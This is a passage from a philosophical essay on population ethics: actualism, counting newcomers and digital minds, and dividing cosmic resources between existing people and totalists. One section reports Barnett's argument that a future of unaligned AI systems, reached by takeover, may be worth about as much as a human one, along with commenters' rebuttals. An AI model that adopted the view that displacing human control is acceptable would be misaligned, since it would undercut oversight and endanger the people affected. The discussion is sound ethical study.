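In the happy case, each choice turns out to be right once we've made it, so actualism can't help us choose. The miserable case is worse, because actualism implies that whatever we do will turn out to be wrong, even though we obviously shouldn't create her.

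Parfit found the same fault in theories about a single life. In his example, he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If we count only the preferences he actually has, whichever option he chooses is better for him than the other. He proposes also counting the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party, but very glad to have read *King Lear*, he should stay at home.

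The remedy works for Parfit because he exists on either evening, with preferences we can compare. Applying it to Ann requires counting the preference she would have if we created her, even if we don't. That fixes the miserable case and implies that we should create her in the happy case. But it also counts a merely possible person's wishes, which actualism was meant to avoid.

### Counting newcomers once they arrive

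We could instead count new beings only once they exist, and then count them fully. This happens automatically if we apply the existing-people standard afresh to each choice, so children born next year will count in decisions made in 2050.

Ordinary births change the group slowly, but a trillion digital minds could arrive in a year and outnumber everyone else by a hundred to one. Suppose the 10 billion people in S own 10 trillion units of resources, or 1,000 each. A newcomer can live a good life on one unit, and the existing people would happily give up a tenth of what they own to see a trillion newcomers exist. By their preferences, the best plan is to create the newcomers, give them one unit each, and keep 900 apiece.

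Once the newcomers are alive, their wishes count too, and they would like more than one unit. If everyone has similar wants, which weaken as they get more, the standard now favours an equal split of about 9.9 units each. The existing people would have given up 100 units each to create the newcomers, but they foresee that they would lose about 990, so they refuse. The newcomers never exist, although both groups might have been pleased with the original plan.

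Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2014) study a similar problem with ordinary families. If the law gives parents no claim on what their children later earn, they can pay more to raise children than they get back. In one of their examples, the outcome when parents have some property rights over their children's income A-dominates the outcome when they have none. The equivalent for the trillion newcomers would be a law, passed before they exist, that guarantees their creators the 900 units.

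A law like that would get the newcomers created, but only by overriding the standard that called for it. Once they exist, their wishes count, yet a bargain they had no part in prevents those wishes from counting fully. One could reply that they aren't wronged, since without the bargain they wouldn't exist, but the same reply would excuse creating a trillion contented servants. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, accepts that a person whose life is worth living is no worse off than if she had never existed, but concludes that we can't explain everything wrong with such choices by asking who is worse off.

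Creators could also avoid the conflict by designing newcomers who want only one unit. Nobody would then have a reason to break the bargain, but the creators would again be shaping the newcomers' wants to suit it.

The rule can also encourage people to create newcomers just to outnumber those who disagree with them. Suppose 6 billion people want to leave distant galaxies untouched and 4 billion want to settle them. If the settlers create just over 2 billion minds that share their view, they become the majority. Their opponents can do the same, and both sides would end up creating supporters as fast as they could. niplav describes an extreme version, a preference for as many copies of itself as possible. If we keep updating the standard to include new preferences, the universe may fill with things that want only this.

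Fixing the group at a particular date would prevent all of these manoeuvres, but it would also give lasting authority to whatever people happened to want then. niplav argues that if only existing preferences matter, we may even have to stop people from changing their minds, because a stable preference implies a preference for its own continued existence. He doesn't think this will arise in practice, since human preferences are too inconsistent. Still, most of us want our values to be able to improve.

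### Successors with aims of their own

If satisfied preferences count no matter who has them, they should count in beings who take over without anyone's permission as well as in beings that existing people chose to create. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, develops this argument for "unaligned" AI systems, which don't share human preferences. He thinks that, under total utilitarianism, a future belonging to such systems may be worth about as much as a human one.

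Barnett starts from the claim that a utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences has no reason to favour human ones. A civilisation of conscious AIs might love making paperclips, and he can't see why an AI's wish for a paperclip should matter much less than a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch. A future in which the AIs get their paperclips would contain satisfied preferences, as would one in which people get their watches.

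Barnett then considers two reasons to think that the human future would be better. One is that AIs with human values might be more likely to be conscious. He doubts this, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe that humans and octopuses are both conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Most theories of consciousness also emphasise kinds of information processing that advanced AI would probably share.

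The other reason is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, so AIs that shared human values might want this too. Barnett calls this argument more plausible but still weak. Few people are totalists, and most who create conscious beings do so for other purposes, such as raising animals for meat. Many would also rather preserve wild nature than replace it with anything happier. He expects that people who controlled AI would use it mainly to increase their own consumption. An AI that cared less about preserving nature might do better by a totalist's standards.

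How much this matters to a totalist depends on what humans would otherwise do. The common-sense utopia achieves about 5 × 10⁻²² of the possible value, so almost any populous AI civilisation would improve on it. Even a one in a million chance of AI successors achieving a millionth of the value of the best feasible future has an expected value of 10⁻¹², about two billion times as much. But if humans would pool most of their wealth to create the happiest possible newcomers, AIs with other aims would find it very hard to create as much value.

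Barnett's argument also needs the AIs' preferences to be of a kind that counts. Someone who counts only a being's desires about its own life, in Parfit's sense, could leave out a wish for more paperclips, just as she leaves out the wish for fourteen stars. The AI might still want to be a successful maker of paperclips, and that desire could count, like the wish of Parfit's exile to be a successful parent. But if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, its wish is never fully satisfied, and an antifrustrationist would count that against creating it.

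Several readers challenged Barnett's essay in the comments, including Ryan and Rohin, who both work on AI safety. Rohin questioned whether AIs would be conscious, or at least whether they would feel pleasure and pain. Animals have to learn and think with the same brain at the same time, and feelings may be how evolution solved that problem. Engineers usually train an AI by measuring its errors and adjusting it from outside, so the system never receives the error signal as something it could feel. Rohin gave an explanation along these lines perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right, and admitted that the number was very made up.

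Rohin also offered a model of values. Suppose an intelligent being could hold any of a million sets of moral values, and humans between them hold a thousand of these, including totalism. If AIs share human values, and each set gets equal weight, totalism gets a weight of one in a thousand. If an AI draws its values at random from the million, totalism gets an expected weight of one in a million. So a totalist should prefer the AIs that share human values by a factor of a thousand.

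Barnett thinks this treats concern for others' happiness as a lucky accident of human history. He thinks creating good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind would arrive at, and that AIs trained on human writing would have our moral concepts even if they didn't have exactly our preferences. He also argues that humans aren't especially utilitarian, so there's no strong reason to expect AIs to be less so. Rohin answered that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AIs may well lack some or all of these.

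Ryan objected that Barnett focused on the wrong source of value. He argued that deliberately creating good lives can produce far more value per unit of computing than the satisfaction that comes as a by-product of work or consumption, so what matters most is how many of those in control would set out to create such lives. Ryan thought current training methods would tend to produce AIs with preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. Even AIs that wanted to create good experiences might have such different ideas of what is good that, by his standards, they would achieve a hundredth as much with the same resources.

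He expects thoughtful humans to come much closer to his own views after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about convergence apply to that hope too, and if they are right, the human future loses some of its advantage. Barnett replied that nobody had shown why humans should be more inclined than AIs to reflect or to act altruistically. Because Barnett is uncertain in both directions, he treats the two futures as roughly equal in expectation. Rohin thought this gave too much weight to mere possibilities. He considered AIs' differences from us a stronger reason to expect them to lack a given human trait than any reason Barnett gave to expect them to have it.

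Another commenter argued that uncertainty favours keeping humans in control for now. If we later conclude that AIs with their own aims are valuable, we can still let them spread, whereas a takeover would be hard to reverse. Barnett denied that waiting is neutral, because everyone alive today will die of old age unless technology prevents it, and the next generation may have quite different values.

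He doesn't think human extinction would be acceptable. It would kill everybody alive at the time, which he considers terrible in itself, and he thinks giving AIs human preferences is clearly worthwhile if only present people count. The 10 billion people in S would presumably agree. On the existing-people standard, their wish not to be killed and replaced counts in full, however contented their successors would be.

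## Can resources be divided so that both standards are nearly met?

Space has far more resources than most people want for themselves, so no one has to be killed or replaced to make room for newcomers. We could leave the existing-people standard as it is, reserve a small share of resources for existing people, and give the rest to newcomers. A totalist values the last galaxy no more than the first, so she would lose almost nothing by giving up the small share. Existing people would also lose little, provided the value they place on additional resources falls fast enough as they get more.

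### Minds that get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than a human. The philosopher Robert Nozick had called such beings utility monsters, because a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Digital minds could qualify just by needing few resources, being quick to copy and running very fast, but they might also enjoy life more. Boredom, tolerance and satisfied appetites limit human pleasure, and engineers could design digital minds without those limits.

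More speculatively, new minds might feel a bliss that no human brain can. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal improves its chances nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, but engineers could build minds whose greatest pleasures are as intense as our worst pains.

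Human-sized minds are also unlikely to be the best use of resources. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, a huge number of tiny minds would be better. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. Any one of these routes would be enough, so Shulman and Bostrom think the case for super-beneficiaries is fairly robust, assuming that digital minds can have wellbeing at all.

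They then compare three policies.

| Policy | Humans' share | Digital minds' share | Value to a totalist | Value to existing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below 1 | 1 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 0.9999 | Perhaps 0.9 or more |

The 0.9 is Shulman and Bostrom's rough judgement, based on the enormous wealth that digital minds would create. A simple model of people's wants gives a similar answer.

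### What a thousandfold cut costs

Suppose that an equal share of the universe would make Farah 10³⁰ times as rich as she is now, and that her satisfaction is logarithmic in wealth, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Her full share would give her thirty tenfold increases. If newcomers take 99.9 per cent of it, she still becomes 10²⁷ times as rich, which is twenty-seven tenfold increases, and she keeps 90 per cent of the gain in satisfaction.

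| Share Farah keeps | Her wealth, compared with now | Gain she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁹ | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10²⁷ | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10²⁶ | 87% |
| One billionth | 10²¹ | 70% |

The starting figure is an assumption, though not an absurd one. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10¹⁴ terawatts and humanity's energy use in the 1970s at about 10 terawatts. On these figures, the 2 × 10²¹ stars of the affectable universe give off nearly 10³⁵ times as much energy as humanity used then. The cut would matter more if the claim were smaller. If Farah could expect to be only a million times richer, losing 99.9 per cent of her claim would take away half of the gain.

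### One galaxy for most people, the rest for totalists

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which most people turn the Milky Way into the common-sense utopia of free and happy people, while a smaller group of totalists settles all the other accessible galaxies. The totalists give up about one part in 20 billion of the accessible resources. *Stratified Utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar outcome in which everyday values get resources near Earth and more exotic ones get distant galaxies and the far future. One commenter there expects the distant resources to be divided among many rival long-term ideals, so totalists might get only some of them.

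Forethought thinks both groups would get a future very close to the best possible by their own standards. That is true if one galaxy nearly satisfies the majority's wants, as the example assumes. But Farah's wants are logarithmic, so she would lose about a third of her gain if her resources were cut to one part in 20 billion.

Totalists might end up with most galaxies through trade, even if they owned few at first. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but acquires most of the coins, because the other collectors would rather have his money. Someone who wants a long, comfortable life near home should be just as willing to sell galaxies she will never visit.

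Uncertainty about who will gain control gives both sides another reason to agree to a division. Suppose that existing people and totalists would otherwise struggle for control of the universe, and that Farah would keep her present wealth if her side lost. With even odds, the struggle is worth half of her possible gain to Farah and half of everything to a totalist. Under the division in which newcomers get 99.9 per cent, she gets 90 per cent of her possible gain and the totalist gets 99.9 per cent of everything. Both prefer the division if Farah's side has between a 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of winning.

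Many other divisions would also be better for both sides than a struggle. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of choosing among them, picks the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If each side were equally likely to win, Farah's side would keep about 1.6 per cent of the resources, which gives her 94 per cent of her gain and the totalists 98.4 per cent of theirs. Tomasik concedes that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness, because a side that is more likely to win can demand more. The newcomers have no power before they exist, so they depend on totalists to bargain for them.

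### Where the bargain breaks down

If Farah wants as many copies of herself as possible, she loses 99.9 per cent of what she wants by giving up 99.9 per cent of her resources, so the totalists have little to offer her. In Tomasik's example, one side wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. If one has a two-thirds chance of winning everything and the other a one-third chance, a guaranteed split in the same proportions is worth exactly as much to each, so neither gains by agreeing. Someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would reject an even split in favour of a coin toss for everything, because half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the value.

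People who value each extra unit of resources equally can still trade if they want different things. For example, someone who wants paperclips could take iron-rich planets and leave the starlight to someone who wants to run happy simulations. One society could also serve two ideals by being both blissful and wise. Forethought doubts that such overlaps would help much if each side's best use of resources is very specific. Two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist.

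So the share that totalists hold at the start matters a lot. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has suitable altruistic preferences, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind. That would leave totalists with roughly 1 per cent of the contested resources, plus whatever value they see in their rivals' projects.

A majority could also ban what a minority values most. If the ban on sentient AI that many Americans favour applied in distant galaxies, totalists could fill those galaxies only with biological beings. By Bostrom's estimates, that would cut the possible population of the Virgo Supercluster from 10³⁸ to 10²³. Most of the people voting for the ban might barely care about other galaxies, but a simple vote would give their mild dislike the same weight as the totalists' intense wish. In a market, the totalists could pay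 them to drop their objection.

Timing matters because people who are already rich have less to lose if a deal fails. Suppose that a millionth of Farah's claim would give her 99 of a possible 100 points of satisfaction, and that the last point grows in proportion to her resources. While everyone is still poor, she has a 98 per cent chance of getting her whole claim and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. That prospect is worth 98 points, so she would accept a guaranteed millionth, worth 99, and let newcomers have the rest. Once she owns the millionth, her 99 points are safe and she is bargaining only over the last one. If she has a 98 per cent chance of winning the remaining galaxies, she will now demand 98 per cent of them.

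Distance is another reason to settle the matter early. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first self-copying probes leave. Delegates to a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster would take up to 55 million years to arrive, and its decisions would take as long to travel back. If a galaxy's inhabitants broke their promises, they could destroy the inspectors. He suggests putting members of every faction in each galaxy so that they can restrain one another, but even this assumes that minds that keep learning will keep the same goals for billions of years.

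Trade also requires several parties with something to offer. If only a few people take control, perhaps none of them will be a totalist. Forethought's argument for trade assumes that at least roughly one person in a million, or 8,000 people today, comes to hold the correct moral view and has resources to devote to it.

### Threats

A trade leaves each side better off than if they had never met, but a threat does not. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She credibly threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on things he finds worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been around.

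Totalists who care about every being's suffering, wherever it happens, would be obvious targets for threats. Suppose the worst use of a star is a thousand times as bad as the best use is good. If people used a thousandth of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would cancel everything good that the rest achieved. Even if nobody carried out a threat, totalists could lose most of their resources by giving in, especially if they refused to make threats of their own.

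If people found a way to prevent such threats, Forethought would expect compromise to fail only by the standards of linear moral views. Totalism is effectively linear, so totalists would still need most other people to have wants that a small share of resources can satisfy. Forethought isn't sure that rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would last. There is little public research on such threats, partly because spreading knowledge of them could make them more likely. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures against the mass production of misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

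### What newcomers could claim

Policy C gives humans a very small share of all resources, but an extremely large amount per person. If the digital minds' 99.99 per cent supported 10³⁸ newcomers, each of the 10 billion humans would own about 10²⁴ times as much as each newcomer, and the newcomers might reasonably ask for a justification.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, a simple utilitarian would say that humans should hand over everything to digital minds, and die out if they were no longer useful. But more ordinary principles also cause problems for humans. If a government paid everyone the same basic income, the payment would shrink as digital minds multiplied, until it could no longer keep a human alive. If the government tried to benefit everyone equally, nearly all the money would go to digital minds, because the cost of one day of human life might buy a year of theirs. And if each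 mind had a vote, digital minds could change the property system that protects the human share. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used similar considerations to argue against creating beings whose claims would outweigh ours.

Humans could insist on favouring their own kind. States already do something similar when they help their own citizens before poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used such arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. A rule that favoured members of our communities over strangers would be less arbitrary, but it would include digital minds who worked alongside us and might exclude humans on the other side of the world.

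One proposed principle is that two beings with the same functions and conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. We can test a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births or require parents to put up money for each child's support. If people could copy themselves at will, the law might require each original to share a single vote with the copies. Similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory, and sharing votes would stop anyone from winning elections by copying supporters.

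Existing people would probably want more than legal protection, because a newcomer majority could change the law. Suppose Farah has logarithmic wants and keeps 0.1 per cent of her claim, but faces a 4 per cent risk that the newcomers will take it and leave her with her present wealth. This prospect is worth 86.4 per cent of her full gain. Giving up nine tenths of her remaining share to remove the risk would raise that to 86.7 per cent, so she would prefer the smaller, secure share.

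Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them loyal, and might object to this too. But programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and there is no natural default. They might also be able to add respect for humans without the guilt or inner conflict that we would fear in an engineered child. These are good reasons to think that such a mind could be content, but they don't show that the arrangement is fair to it, because engineers could also program a mind to consent to an unfair arrangement.

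### Unsure which standard is right

People who can't decide between moral views may want a future that does well on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate why this is difficult with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. One sets no limit on how good or bad the future can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good it can be, so that the worst futures are far worse than the best are good.

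| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The common-sense utopia's average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53.

This calculation assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Nothing in the views themselves requires that, because each one fixes only how its own differences in value compare with one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several other assumptions:

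- The step from the worst feasible future to extinction matters equally on all three.
- The step from the worst feasible future to the best matters equally on all three.
- Each view's values have the same standard deviation across the futures that might happen. This is variance normalisation.
- The views agree wherever they seem to be measuring the same thing. The unlimited view and the ceiling-only view agree about how bad bad things are, and the two views with ceilings agree about how good good things are. On the table's numbers, the best feasible future then counts 10,000 times as much on the unlimited view as on the others.

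Under these assumptions, the value of the common-sense utopia differs greatly between views, as the table shows on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The last column shows the value of the division that leaves the Milky Way to the majority. This is 1 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the other two, assuming the totalists' galaxies contain more good than bad.

| What the three views share | Common-sense utopia alone | Utopia in the Milky Way, totalists elsewhere |
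|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation, if the best and worst futures each have a 1% chance and the others 49% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Agreement between pairs of views | 0.0003 | Over 0.999 |

The method can also change which option comes out better. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a risky one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of the best feasible future and 5 per cent of extinction. The risky option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of the worst. On the original method, the safe option averages 0.53 and the risky one about −333, far worse than extinction. On the pairwise method, the risky option is about ten times as good as the safe one. With their own assumptions about likely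 futures, variance normalisation puts the safe option slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the scale by the best or worst feasible future, because they depend on the size of the universe. Under the original method, the cosmological discoveries of the 1920s would have cut the unlimited view's weight a billionfold in choices about futures of a fixed size. They find the last two methods more plausible, and both give the unlimited view more influence. But Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can recommend a sequence of choices worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one finds at all credible.

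The existing-people standard is not one of the three views. Suppose someone is unsure whether to follow it or totalism, and scores both from 0 to 1 using the values for policies A, B and C. Policy C is the best of the three if her credence in totalism is between about 9 and 99.99 per cent. But if she thinks 10,000 times as much is at stake under totalism as under the existing-people standard, policy B, which gives humans nothing, is best once that credence passes 47 per cent.

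Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling uncertainty would devote everything to super-beneficiaries even if totalism were unlikely to be right, but they find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. If people's wants are like Farah's, even the lopsided weighting supports this, provided we can choose the size of the share. With equal credence in both standards and 10,000 times as much at stake on totalism, the best share for existing humans is about 1.4 millionths of all resources, and they would still keep about 80 per cent of their gain.
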